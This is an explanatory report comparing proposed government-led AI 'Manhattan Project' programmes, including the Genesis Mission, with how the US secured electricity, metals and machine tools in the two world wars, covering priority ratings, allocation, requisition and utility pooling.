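# What past state-directed energy mobilizations suggest about government-led AI megaprojects

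## What is a state-directed energy mobilization, and why is AI compared to one?

The Manhattan Project was the US Army programme, led by General Leslie Groves, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Enriching uranium took a great deal of electricity, and the government had to find generators, copper and steel that every other war programme also needed. Governments have mobilized electricity for strategic ends before and since, but officials in Washington usually have this case in mind when they compare artificial intelligence (AI) to a great state project.

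An official version of the comparison came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to monitor the economic and security relationship with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) ahead of rivals. The report, which all 12 commissioners voted for, defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human abilities in every cognitive domain. To support the program, it recommended that Congress give the executive branch multiyear contracting authority and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. It also recommended that Congress direct the defense secretary to give AI-related goods a "DX rating", the top grade in the system that moves defense orders to the front of a manufacturer's queue.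 *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) reported that the commission stressed partnerships with private firms but gave no specific investment strategies.

Three months later, Energy Secretary Chris Wright made the comparison in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the government had enriched uranium during the war. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he told reporters on 28 February 2025. In his remarks, China took the place of Nazi Germany (WUOT, 2025). The phrase also appears in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*. Wright was there for an event at which more than 1,000 scientists tried out frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. Nine national laboratories and OpenAI hosted it together, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary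 Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab* (2025).

The Nashville station WPLN reported that Wright had come that day to promote nuclear power at Oak Ridge, mainly to supply AI. Senator Bill Hagerty of Tennessee told the same gathering that winning the AI race takes computing power and energy. Wright later repeated the comparison on X, calling the AI race "the second Manhattan project", according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. By September 2026, comparisons of AI to nuclear weapons were ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026).

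### Four instruments of control

In a state-directed energy mobilization, a government takes control of electricity, or of the equipment and materials that produce it, to push through a project it regards as strategic. Governments have used four instruments to do this, often several at once.

1. Priority. The government puts a rating on an order, and the manufacturer must fill that order before lower-rated ones. The Manhattan Project could use a rating called AAA in this way, as Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, note.
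2. Allocation. The government divides a fixed supply among users by quota. During the war the War Production Board (WPB), the agency that ran US industrial mobilization, shared out the country's steel, copper and aluminium among the military services and other claimants.
3. Requisition. The state takes property or output by compulsion, normally with compensation. The Manhattan Project forced homeowners off land that it wanted for its sites. Applied to electricity, the same power would hand a private plant's output to a weapons factory.
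4. Direct state construction. The state pays for new plant and owns it. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal power company that supplied Oak Ridge, built its dams this way.

The ranking reflects how much of the decision the state takes over. A priority rating changes only whose orders are filled first. An allocation also settles how much each user gets, and requisition takes the asset itself from its owner. Construction comes last because it leaves private owners with no say over what gets built, where, or for whom, even when private firms build under contract. That placement is perhaps odd, since construction may coerce nobody beyond the people who lived on the site.

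### Power, energy and capacity

Power is the rate at which a system supplies electricity, measured in megawatts (MW). A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Energy is the total amount supplied over time, measured on household bills in kilowatt-hours (kWh). A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kWh. Generating capacity is the most power a plant or system can produce.

New York City's consumption illustrates how energy, power and capacity relate. The city uses about 50 TWh of energy a year, or 50,000 GWh. A year has 8,760 hours, so the average power is 50,000 ÷ 8,760, or about 5.7 GW. Berg and Ho, who make this calculation, add that the city's peak draw is about double the average. A system with only 5.7 GW of capacity would fail on the busiest days, so New York needs more than 11 GW, much of which stands idle for most of the year.

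A project's share of a country's electricity can mean its share of the energy used or of the generating capacity, and the two figures can be far apart even when both are right. A factory that runs day and night takes a bigger share of the energy than of the capacity, because its demand is steady while the rest of the country's rises and falls.

A uranium enrichment plant is that kind of factory. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that a uranium bomb needs in high concentration. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which behaves nearly identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to separate the two by their tiny difference in mass. At Oak Ridge, the Y-12 plant sent beams of charged uranium through magnetic fields, which bend the path of the lighter atoms slightly more. Gaseous diffusion instead pumps uranium as a gas through thousands of porous barriers.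 Both methods repeat a very small gain many times, with magnets or pumps that run on electricity around the clock.

AI training works in a similar way. A model consists largely of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. The chips that calculate these adjustments turn the electricity they draw into heat, and cooling the building takes more electricity. According to Berg and Ho, a server with eight of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 kilowatts per chip. A hundred thousand of these chips at full load would need about 128 megawatts, or roughly 140 megawatts with a 10 per cent allowance for cooling and other overheads.

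Enriching uranium and training an AI model both use a large amount of electricity to make something small that a state can store, guard or lose. Enrichment produces a few dozen kilograms of metal, and training produces a computer file of the model's weights, which is harder to guard. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that stopping well-resourced states from stealing a model's weights may be impossible without government help. A trained model also uses power every time somebody runs it, whereas enriched uranium needs no more electricity to stay enriched.

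### The range of government-led AI projects

In this report, a government-led AI project is any frontier AI effort whose aims and resources the state directs. Hastings-Woodhouse treats government control as a spectrum, with a single centralized project under direct federal control at the extreme end. It helps to distinguish four points on the spectrum, because officials and commentators use "Manhattan Project" for all of them.

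The mildest form of state direction is contracting, in which the state pays private firms to work towards its aims and the firms can refuse. Such contracting exists, and the commission's proposal for multiyear contracts would have extended it.

In the favoured-company model, the state ties itself to one or a few firms through shares or privileged terms. In late 2026 this was still mostly talk for frontier AI developers. Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, described June discussions about federal shares in OpenAI, with no final terms. A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a 5 per cent stake for US sovereign funds in each leading AI company. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted 50 per cent. The federal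 government already holds shares in the chipmaker Intel, as Cameron (2026) points out in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, so a state stake in a technology company would not be new.

Compulsory pooling of compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI, would go much further. The state would order the owners of compute to make it available to one project. Berg and Ho define an "AI Manhattan Project" by three features: the US government starts it, private compute is consolidated, and investment in compute reaches a share of national income like that of the Manhattan or Apollo programmes at their peaks. Those shares were 0.4 and 0.8 per cent respectively, or about $122 billion and $244 billion a year in today's economy. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that extends wartime economic powers into peacetime, might permit pooling. On a literal reading,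 the president could compel firms to accept contracts and control the distribution of computing resources, which could leave nobody outside the project with enough chips for a frontier training run, although the companies' ownership would not change. It is contested whether the law allows this, particularly without the backing of Congress or the courts.

Full nationalization, in which the state owns the companies or their AI work outright, is only a proposal. Ackerman was still urging it at the end of October in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). Opponents include Adam Thierer, who wrote the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

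Federal AI policy in the autumn of 2026 was towards the mild end of state direction. On 29 September President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Days later the president announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Trump had just signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House,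 2026, *Fact Sheet*), so the name does not in itself point to a crash programme for machines that outthink people.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, is the federal programme that comes closest to the rhetoric. Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The administration was not wholly consistent about its model, though. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) credits the Apollo programme as the inspiration and promises a "historic mobilization of resources".

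The Energy Department wants American scientists and engineers to be twice as productive within ten years, and their work to have twice the impact (quoted in McKenzie, 2025). To that end, the energy secretary must build a shared computing platform that joins the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services to federal scientific data, AI models trained for particular sciences, and automated laboratories. Within 60 days of the order, the secretary had to list at least 20 scientific and technical challenges in fields such as biotechnology, semiconductors and nuclear energy. By August 2026, 270 days after the order, the department was to try to show the platform working on at least one of them.

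The order contains none of the four instruments. The energy secretary gains no power to assign priority ratings to purchase orders, ration chips or electricity, or take over plants. Companies join through research agreements, and the work depends on money that Congress appropriates. The secretary reports to the president each year on the platform's capabilities, users, results and partnerships, and on any further authority the mission needs, but the list of topics does not include safety. The order does require cybersecurity standards and vetting of users, and LawAI, a legal research group, saw the order as a chance to modernize oversight of dual-use research, which could serve weapons as well as medicine or industry.

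By its first anniversary, Genesis had become a large grant programme with corporate partners. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the first year. EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* reports that they came from more than 5,000 proposals and that Nvidia has committed computing resources and expertise. The funding is modest compared with the Manhattan Project's. Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reports $159 million in the October round of larger awards. That is only one round, but it is about a thousandth of the $122 billion that would match the Manhattan Project's peak year as a share of the economy. Some of the money may not be new, although Darío Gil, the official in charge, disputed reports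 that his office was diverting funds from other research in an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*.

### Three arguments that use the comparison

People who cite the Manhattan Project in debates about AI are usually arguing about feasibility, oversight or safety culture, and the history is relevant to each in a different way.

The commission's proposal rests on the claim that such a project is feasible. If a government once found the electricity and equipment for a vast new industry in a few years, perhaps it could do so again, and faster than companies working through ordinary markets. Berg and Ho estimate that a national project might need 7.4 GW for a single training effort, more than New York City's average demand.

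Arguments about oversight start from the concentration of power. Gibbons observes that a US president can order a nuclear launch alone, and that the heads of a few AI companies now decide alone whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Moving frontier AI into a state project would change who holds that power but might not spread it. For that reason, Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a board of technical experts with legal authority to approve or block the training of new models.

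Safety culture means the habits and incentives that determine whether people in an organization report hazards, heed them and act on them even when doing so slows their work. A race puts pressure on those habits, and Wright's version of the comparison is about a race that the United States must win. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving technical staff protected channels for dissent and an emergency pause that they can trigger themselves. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that this would be enough. They say a US national project could impose safeguards centrally, but they rate its risk of losing control of advanced AI as high, the same rating they give today's lightly regulated competition between companies.

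## How did governments take control of electricity?

The US government had the legal power to seize electricity in both world wars but seldom used it, although the First World War mobilization began with a seizure. New power stations met much of the extra demand from war factories, and running existing stations as a single system met much of the rest. Officials also ranked users by priority in case supply ran short.

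### The Niagara requisition of 1917

In 1917 the Niagara Falls Power Company generated electricity from river water that it diverted through a canal above the falls. On 28 December the Secretary of War wrote to the company in the president's name, requisitioning all the electricity it could produce with the canal's water and promising fair compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court later accepted, in *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931), that his authority came from the National Defense Act of 1916. In wartime, that law let the president place compulsory orders with companies for the kinds of goods they normally made.

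The government never took delivery of the electricity it requisitioned. In an agreement made at the same time, the Secretary waived delivery as long as the company sold the electricity to a list of named firms in set amounts, and the company waived compensation as long as it could carry on its business. The government therefore used requisition, its strongest legal power, mainly to choose who received the electricity.

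The International Paper Company was not on the list. Its mill drew water directly from the canal under a right that New York law treated as real estate. It took 730 of the 10,000 cubic feet a second that the power company could divert. On 29 December the Secretary's representative told the power company that the requisition covered this water too, so that the power company could generate more electricity. Officials gave the mill time to use up its stock. The mill stopped drawing water on 7 February 1918 and could not resume until midnight on 30 November, 19 days after the armistice. The Court of Claims found that the stoppage had cost $304,685.36 in direct overheads, but dismissed the mill's suit.

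The Supreme Court ruled for the mill in January 1931, nearly 13 years after the water stopped. The government's lawyers had argued that Congress never authorized the taking of water rights. They also argued that the state had taken nothing, since it had only arranged for one private company to supply others, and that any harm to the mill came from wartime regulation, for which the state owes no payment. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes dismissed the argument about authority. The government had acted without difficulty, he wrote, "until the time comes to pay for what it has had". He reasoned that private firms' use of the power made no difference, because officials could direct it to them only after taking it. Three justices dissented without giving reasons.

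The ruling clearly protected owners, but its protection of customers was much less clear. Holmes distinguished the mill's case from an earlier one in which the government had taken a steel company's whole output, leaving the company unable to keep its contract with a customer. That customer had lost a delivery, whereas the mill had lost property. Most electricity users have only a contract with their supplier, so by this reasoning a government that seized a power station's output would owe the owner compensation but might owe the users nothing.

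Requisition changed who used Niagara's power, but it could add little to the total. The War Department needed new machines to do that, so in May 1918 the Secretary of War ordered an extension of 100,000 horsepower, or about 75 MW. At the department's suggestion, the local power companies merged so that one firm held all the water rights. *Niagara Falls 100,000-Hp. Development* (Harper, Shepard and colleagues, 1920) reports that the first unit started running 19 months after the order. John Harper, the company's chief engineer, thought that 14 months would probably have been enough if work had kept its wartime pace after the armistice. Even then, the unit would have started in July 1919, eight months after the fighting ended.

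### The 1941 drought and the emergency clause

Congress created a less drastic power in 1935. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act let the Federal Power Commission, then the regulator of interstate electricity, order utilities to connect their lines temporarily and to generate, deliver or exchange power. The commission could do this during any war or whenever it found that an emergency existed, according to the U.S. Code. Owners kept their plants but lost some control over how to run them. The energy secretary holds this authority today. Outside emergencies, the commission relied mostly on persuasion. *Federal Power Commission*, an entry in the wartime handbook of federal agencies, describes regional districts for voluntary interconnection, with compulsion allowed only in certain circumstances.

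The need for such a power became obvious in 1941, before the United States entered the war. The Southeast depended on hydroelectric dams, and its aluminium and alloy plants were expanding for defence orders. Time magazine reported that the region's rainfall was 50 per cent below normal and some TVA reservoirs were down by 60 per cent. Leland Olds, the FPC's chairman, estimated that the Southeast would be 1 GW short of power before the end of the year. He called in TVA officials and the heads of the private power companies.

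In a drought, a dam can still run all its turbines, but not for long, so the shortage is at first one of energy more than of capacity. A neighbouring system that burns coal can carry part of the load while the reservoirs recover, but only if lines connect the two systems and their owners are willing to trade. Olds therefore needed to bring the TVA and its private rivals together.

Interconnection did not fully protect the region from shortages. Time reported that the FPC and Commonwealth & Southern, a private utility group, were working out a rationing system to start on 16 June. Atlanta had stopped playing baseball at night, and many towns were dimming their streets. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, warned of a greater shortage to come.

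The effect of Section 202(c) is harder to measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* cites one count of 29 uses before 2000, 22 of them connected with the Second World War. No single federal archive holds the early orders, so the count may be incomplete, and it does not show how many megawatts each order moved. Still, 22 is a small number for a war in which the WPB issued thousands of directives to manufacturers for the Manhattan Project alone.

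### Pooling under the War Production Board

After Pearl Harbor, new power stations needed the same copper, steel and factory time as ships and shells. The WPB therefore wanted as few new stations as possible without hurting the war effort. Julius Krug led this work in the board's Power Branch and later in its Office of War Utilities. One of his harder problems was in the Pacific Southwest.

Kroneberg (1945), an engineer writing from the Southern California Edison Company's side, puts the new war load in southern California at about 1,000 MW. It came from aluminium, magnesium and steel works, synthetic rubber and aircraft factories, shipyards and military camps. The region's utilities had planned new power plants, but the materials for them were scarce. In 1942 Krug came to southern California, called the utility executives together and proposed that they run all their systems as one, which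 would let them put off 715 MW of planned capacity. Every utility agreed.

A committee of engineers, set up in May 1942, did the detailed work. Each utility sent its forecasts of demand and supply to Southern California Edison, whose staff combined them for the whole area and sent copies to the WPB and the other companies. The engineers then looked for places that would run short of power, lines between neighbouring utilities that were too weak, and contracts that got in the way of exchanging power. They recommended new generators or lines only where they saw no alternative. The pool grew to cover all of California and nearly all of Arizona and Nevada.

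Pooling saves capacity because utilities do not all peak at the same time. Suppose one company serves factories and needs 500 MW in the afternoon but 350 MW in the evening, while its neighbour serves homes and has the opposite pattern. Separately they need 1,000 MW of plant between them, but together they never need more than 850 MW. They can also share the spare machines each would otherwise keep for breakdowns, and use all the available water power before anyone burns oil.

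By early 1945 the area had met the 1,000 MW of new load with only 550 MW of new capacity, not counting a 90 MW generator that started up at Boulder Dam in November 1944. From 1939 to 1944, electricity sales in the three states nearly doubled while capacity grew by 25 per cent.

Measures other than pooling also helped. The whole country kept its clocks an hour ahead all year, a policy called "war time", so less of the evening lighting load coincided with factory demand. Kroneberg estimated that this cut the utilities' peaks by about 10 per cent and may have saved 250 MW of plant in the Pacific Southwest, though he warned that nobody could measure the effect accurately. If the figures are comparable, the clock change accounts for more than half of the 450 MW that the region did without. Engineers also blew air over transformers to raise their capacity by a quarter or more, brought spare transformers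 into use, and accepted worse voltage control than in peacetime.

The pool proved useful when another water shortage threatened. In January 1944, water supplies in California and on the Colorado River looked likely to be below normal for the year. In February, the WPB and the federal petroleum agency met the electricity, oil and gas companies, and together they arranged to burn surplus gas in place of scarce fuel oil. Southern California Edison's steam plants took more gas when the pipelines had a surplus and less when they did not. Kroneberg reports that the programme cut the use of fuel oil for power by about half, and he mentions no cuts in supply to customers.

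The utilities joined the pool voluntarily, but their consent is somewhat less impressive because the government had already closed off the main alternative. A company that stayed out would still have needed the War Production Board's help to get materials for a new plant. The board's *Utilities Order U-1* (1944) shows how tight this control was by January of that year. Utilities could get parts for routine upkeep with a standing priority rating, but they generally had to apply to the board for any addition to their plant that used more than $1,500 worth of materials, and they could not split a job to get under the limit. The order also limited deliveries and stocks.

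### Whether the country escaped rationing

In a speech to the TVA's distributors in Chattanooga, which Kroneberg quotes, Krug said of his own work that he did not know of a single plant that had been delayed for want of electricity. The War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945), which Krug signed as chairman, is more measured but supports him. It reports that US power stations generated 231 TWh in 1944, over 100 TWh more than in 1939, and that there was "no important shortage of electric energy".

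The board allocated new electric services "to some extent" because meters, small transformers, poles and copper wire were scarce. A household or business could therefore have to wait for a line even if its power use was unrestricted. About 125,000 farms got electricity for the first time in 1944, and the programme gave first preference to dairy and other farms where it would directly raise food output.

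The board also resisted pressure to end war time, calculating that a return to standard time would probably require another 1,000 MW of generating capacity and a million more tons of coal a year. It had some luck too, since cuts in aluminium production freed a large amount of power, 20,000 kWh for every ton of metal not made.

Some of the saving came from postponing repairs. Utilities normally repaired their machines in summer, when demand dropped. During the war the summer lull disappeared and the repairs went undone. In 1944 the board authorized more generating capacity for 1945 and 1946, mainly so that utilities could take overloaded equipment out of service and restore it. A sharp fall in coal output in December 1944 then threatened power generation directly, and the system had less slack to absorb it.

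Outright seizure played little part in this record, and in one case it reduced the supply. Late in 1942 the Treasury requisitioned two 42.5 MW generators from Southern California Edison's Long Beach plant to ship to an ally that had lost a large power station. Officials helped the company find a replacement, an 80 MW machine that a manufacturer had started for a cancelled project in the Midwest. The exchange took about ten months. The 85 MW removed was roughly 2 per cent of the area's generating capacity, at a time when the area was absorbing 1,000 MW of war load.

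Pooling, new plants and control over materials seem to have supplied nearly all of the additional power, at least in the regions with good records. The evidence does not show whether the utilities would have pooled so readily without the threat of compulsion. Kroneberg credits cooperation, but an author so close to the utilities would be likely to favor that explanation.

### Hanford's claim on Bonneville

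Officials went further for Hanford, in Washington state, where the Manhattan Project built reactors to make plutonium for bombs. The reactors needed a constant flow of river water to cool them. According to the Manhattan District's (1947) official history of the project's priorities, Hanford was ready to operate in the summer of 1944, and even a short loss of power would have been disastrous.

Hanford bought its electricity from the Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sold power from the government's dams on the Columbia River. Engineers first installed automatic relays and switches to reduce the physical risk of an interruption. But in an emergency, Bonneville might still be unable to serve Hanford and all its other customers at once. After a series of meetings with the army and Bonneville, the WPB issued a directive in September 1944 requiring Bonneville, in such an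 emergency, to deliver Hanford's full requirement "in preference to deliveries to any other customers, regardless of contractual obligations".

On paper, the Bonneville directive was nearly as forceful as the Niagara requisition, because it let a government agency break its contracts with everyone else. According to the Manhattan District, no occasion to use it ever arose, so nobody lost power. The directive also required Bonneville to act only within the capacity of its installed equipment, a limit that no legal wording could remove. It settled in advance who would go without, so that officials would not have to argue about it during a blackout. Hanford's steady supply in 1944 and 1945 is therefore evidence of good engineering and sufficient capacity, but little evidence of how well an overriding priority works when people have to obey it.

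### Secrecy and the gas shortage of 1944–45

The WPB also ranked natural gas users, and it had to apply that ranking in late December 1944 and January 1945, when severe cold hit the Middle West. The cold raised demand for heating, froze valves in the supply mains, and formed frost inside the pipes that restricted the flow. The board's gas section had classified every factory that used natural gas by its importance to the war, to decide which to cut off first. Class VII was the highest ordinary rating. Two classes ranked above it: VII-A, for especially urgent users, and VII-B, for vital manufacturers where even a brief shutdown would ruin a long process.

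Those ratings were accurate only if officials knew what each factory made and for whom. The Manhattan Project, the country's top-priority programme, had deliberately played down its links with its suppliers. In a hurried survey, its staff found that the board had misclassified plants at seven essential suppliers, including Corning Glass Works and the Duriron Company of Dayton, Ohio, which made valves. Only months earlier, the project had reserved about 95 per cent of Duriron's capacity for machining alloy steel, but the board had given the company the wrong priority for gas.

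The army arranged immediate inspections of the plants. Two of them, which each used less than 100,000 cubic feet of gas a day, went into the top class. National Carbon's works in West Virginia had its 2.4 million cubic feet a day divided between the two special classes. Republic Steel's plant at Massillon, Ohio, received only the ordinary Class VII rating because it could burn gas from coke ovens instead. The inspectors had to visit the plants to distinguish how much each one needed the gas from how important it was.

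The shortage was serious but limited. The War Production Board (WPB) reported that it had curtailed gas to important war plants on only a few days of 1944, all in the Appalachian area, though its figures stop before the January cold. The Manhattan District's history does not mention any lost production at the seven companies, but it does suggest why the Hanford arrangement was easier to get right. Bonneville had to know about one very large customer, which the WPB could name in a directive. The gas section had to rank every factory on its lists, and a supplier of secret parts looked much like any other valve maker or glassworks.

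Several times that winter, the government suspended non-essential rail freight in the eastern half of the country. The project could not ask for a blanket exemption without revealing how many shipments were its own. Instead, its field offices reported each stranded car as they learned of it, and the army's Transportation Corps told the railways to move it. The project's history records no delay from the embargoes.

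## How did governments decide who got generators, steel and machine tools?

The WPB's ranking of gas users was a small part of its system of controls. From 1942 the board decided who could buy generators, steel, machine tools and many other products, and which orders factories had to fill first. It added new controls because each existing one failed under some kind of pressure. The Manhattan District, the Army organization that ran the bomb project, used all of them.

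### Ratings and the manufacturer's queue

The Second War Powers Act of 1942 let the president require a company to accept a defence order and fill it ahead of other orders. Roosevelt passed that power to the War Production Board. According to its report on 1944, the board delegated part of the power to the agencies that did the buying, chiefly the War and Navy Departments and the Maritime Commission, which was responsible for merchant ships.

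An officer who wanted electric motors issued a certificate that gave the order a delivery date and a grade, which set its place in the manufacturer's queue. The grades that mattered most to the Manhattan Project were, from lowest to highest, AA-3, AA-2X, AA-1 and AAA. A contractor could pass its grade on to its own suppliers, but only for materials that would go into the product or maintain its minimum working stocks. It needed a separate certificate to buy a new lathe. Without that limit, a contractor with one urgent order could have re-equipped its whole factory with tools that other war plants needed. Companies that broke the rules risked prosecution, and the board could cut off their supply of scarce materials after a hearing.

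The War Production Board's *Priorities* (1943), a monthly guide, gave businesses the rules and listed the board's 12 regional and 126 district offices. In May 1943 the board stopped countersigning most certificates from the military services, but it kept checking those for capital equipment and machine tools. Machine tools are the lathes, grinders and boring mills that shape metal parts, and every new arms factory needed them. Three-quarters of the country's machine tool output went to the armed forces.

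When two orders had the same rating, the earlier one came first, which favoured buyers who could plan far ahead. The board ran into this problem with truck tyres in 1944. The Army could predict how many tyres would wear out and order replacements very early. A company building new Army trucks could not order tyres until it knew the size of its contract, so its order waited behind the Army's orders for replacements, although the Army needed both. The board concluded that ratings were not enough and had tyre makers reserve fixed shares of their capacity for each kind of buyer.

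### Quarterly quotas of metal

Ratings also did nothing to limit total demand. *Coordinating the War Agencies*, a chapter of an official history of the wartime government, compares agencies that commit resources independently to people who can all write cheques on one bank account and soon overdraw it. An agency paid nothing extra to give an order a high rating, so a steel mill could receive far more urgent orders than it could fill.

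The WPB's solution for metals was the Controlled Materials Plan, which it announced in November 1942. The plan came partly into operation on 1 April 1943 and fully on 1 July, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Interrelated Methods Distribution Materials and Fabricated Parts* (1943). It covered steel, copper and aluminium, and every quarter it worked like this:

1. Each agency with a claim on metal, such as the Navy Department or the War Food Administration, forecast how much it would need. There were 14 of these agencies in 1943 and 13 in 1944.
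2. The board's Requirements Committee estimated how much metal would be available and divided it among them.
3. The agencies divided their shares among their main contractors, along with approved production schedules. The contractors passed part of their shares to their own suppliers.
4. Contractors and suppliers used their shares to order metal from the mills.

Every order drew on somebody's share, so orders to the mills could not exceed the total the committee had handed out. The committee deliberately handed out more metal than it expected to have, because some shares always went unused when a factory ran short of workers or an agency changed its plans.

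The board chose these three metals because nearly every munitions programme used them, so it could control a programme's size by controlling its metal. By the second quarter of 1944 it could meet all military requirements, partly because several military and export programmes had shrunk. It concluded that manpower and certain common components now limited war production. Steel became scarcer again that summer.

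The plan suited programmes with settled designs. The Manhattan District was often planning, designing, buying and building at the same time, and it could not forecast its needs accurately. It sometimes changed designs in the middle of a quarter, then made emergency requests for some metals and returned surpluses of others at the end of the quarter. The District records that it always obtained the amounts it required. Its poor forecasts therefore probably hurt other users more than the project, because nobody else could plan to use metal that the District had reserved and later gave back.

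### Frozen schedules and directives

A shipyard with plenty of steel could still stop work for lack of engines or bearings, so from February 1943 the board scheduled the scarcest components in detail. Manufacturers reported each month what they planned to ship, and the board's staff compared these plans with what buyers wanted. The staff sometimes moved orders from one company to a competitor so that each plant could concentrate on what it made best. The board then froze the schedule for a set period, during which a new order could not displace scheduled ones because it had a higher rating. According to the Manhattan District, the purpose was to reduce the output that factories lost when officials kept raising the ratings of particular orders.

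A directive could override a frozen schedule. In January 1945 the board directed the Automatic Transportation Company of Chicago, which made industrial trucks, to swap two deliveries. A paper company was due to receive a truck in February, and the Manhattan Project's works in Tennessee was due to receive one in March. The swap gave the Tennessee works its truck a month earlier and made the paper company wait an extra month, but it did not increase the number of trucks made.

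Directives also helped the landing craft and heavy artillery programmes, among others. By the end of 1944 the board was considering tighter limits on directives, partly because each one was likely to create a conflict with some other programme. It used requisition far less, seizing materials or property only seven times in 1944 and approving 46 seizures by other agencies.

### Priority inflation at General Electric

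In July 1942 the Army and Navy Munitions Board, which assigned priority ratings to military work, gave the Manhattan Project its first rating, AA-3, the same grade as other war construction. This modest rating helped to hide the project's importance. A higher one was also hard to get, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved AA-1 and AA-2 for programmes such as landing craft, aircraft, rubber and high-octane petrol, and had forbidden their use for construction.

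In September 1942 the District gained the power to assign AAA, the highest priority rating, to any item it could not otherwise get in time. The Army still barred it from using AA-1, the next rating down.

In a letter of 7 February 1943, General Leslie Groves wrote that with an AA-3 priority rating, delivery of equipment from General Electric "could not even be scheduled". The Manhattan District was negotiating for about $5 million worth, and more than 80 per cent of the orders at the five plants involved already carried the higher AA-1 rating. Groves had to use the still higher AAA rating for a large part of the order.

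A priority grade loses its force when too many orders carry it. Suppose a plant can make 100 motors a month and has 500 on order, of which 400 are AA-1. An AA-3 order has to wait at least four months, and longer if new AA-1 orders arrive in the meantime. A new AA-1 order also has to wait four months, behind the existing ones, so its buyer has good reason to ask for AAA. If enough buyers succeed, AAA orders will form a long queue as well. The Manhattan District's history describes this priority inflation as a gradual process that lasted throughout the war.

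Groves preferred the AA-1 rating to AAA. AAA put his equipment ahead of all other urgent orders, while AA-1 would have placed it among them, and he argued that using the lower grade would benefit the war effort as a whole. Five days later the Army let the District issue AA-1 and AA-2X ratings, on the understanding that it would always use the lowest grade that would secure delivery on time.

Over two years, the project's general rating also rose from AA-3 to AA-2X in March 1943 and then to AA-1 in July 1944. Other construction projects had moved up each time too, so the increases only kept the project level with them.

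### AAA ratings and steel directives

Between October 1942 and March 1946 the District issued AAA certificates worth more than $77 million. From October 1944 through February 1945, it accounted for $9 million, or 41 per cent, of the about $22 million in AAA certificates for all purposes. The rest of the Army accounted for $5 million.

These were small sums in a country that was producing more than $5 billion worth of munitions a month. The comparison is loose, because a certificate often covered one missing part of a much larger job. But it suggests that officials kept the AAA rating rare, and the rating was useful because it was rare. In October 1942 Colonel J. C. Marshall, then head of the District, told his area engineers to ask for a higher rating only as a last resort. They had to give an honest delivery date, not "as soon as possible". If a manufacturer lacked only a bolt, they were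 not to request a higher rating for the whole engine. They also had to list which orders the new rating would delay, and by how long.

The District benefited from directives more than any other wartime programme. The WPB's steel division issued about 1,200 Series 5 directives, its highest type, for the District. A mill that received one had to fill the order by the stated date, even if that conflicted with its other instructions, unless those came from another Series 5 directive for the same product.

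Even this was not always fast enough. In May 1944 the Army's supply command agreed that Groves or his liaison officer in Washington could declare a request an emergency. The command's representatives at the WPB then had to try to get the request approved within 24 hours and, if they failed, appeal immediately to a higher authority.

By late 1944 the board sometimes had to protect the project's orders from one another, a problem that higher priority over other customers could not solve. In October it directed the Imperial Brass Company of Chicago to make 11,900 brass valves for the project without regard to any other customer. It made an exception for other Manhattan District orders already on a satisfactory schedule, which the directive would otherwise have delayed.

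### Silver, used tools and borrowed machinery

The District met some of its largest needs without joining a queue. The best-known case is the silver it used at Y-12, the plant that separated uranium with magnets. The magnets needed huge coils of conducting metal, and the District used silver because it found that taking enough copper, the obvious choice, would seriously disrupt other programmes, especially shell manufacture.

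Silver conducts electricity at least as well as copper, and the Treasury had a large stock of it. The first estimate for the magnets was about 6,000 tons, but additions to the plant raised the total to about 14,700. The under secretary of the Treasury approved the transfer after the War Department promised to guard the metal. Other war plants had already borrowed silver, but only in very small amounts. The loan did not reduce the shell factories' copper supply, as a high priority rating for copper would have.

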